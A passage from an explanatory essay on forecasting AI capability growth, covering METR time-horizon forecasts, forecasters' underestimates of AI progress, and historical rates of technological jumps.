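On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted the longest 50% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The best model at the time had a horizon of about 5 hours. In February, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. By 5 March, Cotra considered her forecast much too conservative. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) guessed that the true horizon would be over 100 hours by December.

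She relied on more than METR's uncertain 12-hour estimate. METR's suite had 19 tasks that METR thought would take people more than 8 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Companies had also reported agents finishing well-specified software projects that would take a person weeks or months.

Cotra's January forecast was wrong more about the rate of growth than about the shape of the curve. Going from 5 hours to 24 in a year takes a doubling about every five months. With the doubling time of 3.6 months that METR's later data suggest, 5 hours would become 50 in a year. In November, METR reported that the best models could complete tasks about a working week long, near or above the top of Cotra's January range. (METR had changed its tasks by then, so the comparison is rough.) A modest error in the growth rate is enough to explain the miss without a leap, though the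 progress could easily have felt like a jump during the year.

Groups of forecasters have underestimated AI progress. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters, people with outstanding records of prediction, gave it 2.3%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. On the institute's newer panel, the median expert expects artificial general intelligence, under a demanding definition, in 2050 and the median superforecaster expects it in 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100. Nobody can score those forecasts yet, but the institute says recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

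Scores on single tests are especially hard to forecast. On the narrow test in the first example, a forecaster who expects the right growth but six months too late will predict 18% when the true score is 82%. On the index, the same mistake in timing causes an error of 7.5 points.

Researchers who study AI acceleration were also surprised. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected Anthropic to have sped up substantially, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

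### How often have other technologies jumped?

Large jumps in technology have happened, but rarely. In 2020, the research group AI Impacts published an overview of its search for such jumps in nearly 40 technological trends. It measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the previous rate. It found ten jumps that clearly amounted to more than a century of progress, and 53 that were smaller or less certain. One of the ten was nuclear weapons, which released far more energy per kilogram than any earlier explosive. Another was the 1987 discovery of a material that became superconducting at a much higher temperature than any known before.

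The group looked partly for cases where people already suspected a jump, so its sample probably overstates how common jumps are. Even so, most of the trends it studied had no jump of the largest kind. A forecaster with no special knowledge of AI should therefore expect steady progress in most years, but leave some room for a jump.

By this measure Mythos Preview was a very small jump, equal to about five months of progress at Anthropic's earlier rate. But the measure suits slow-moving fields better than AI, where a year of progress can change what a system can do. For example, a 15-point jump on Epoch's index would equal one year of progress, far too little to make the group's list of ten. Yet it would raise a system's score on the narrow test above from 5% to 95%.
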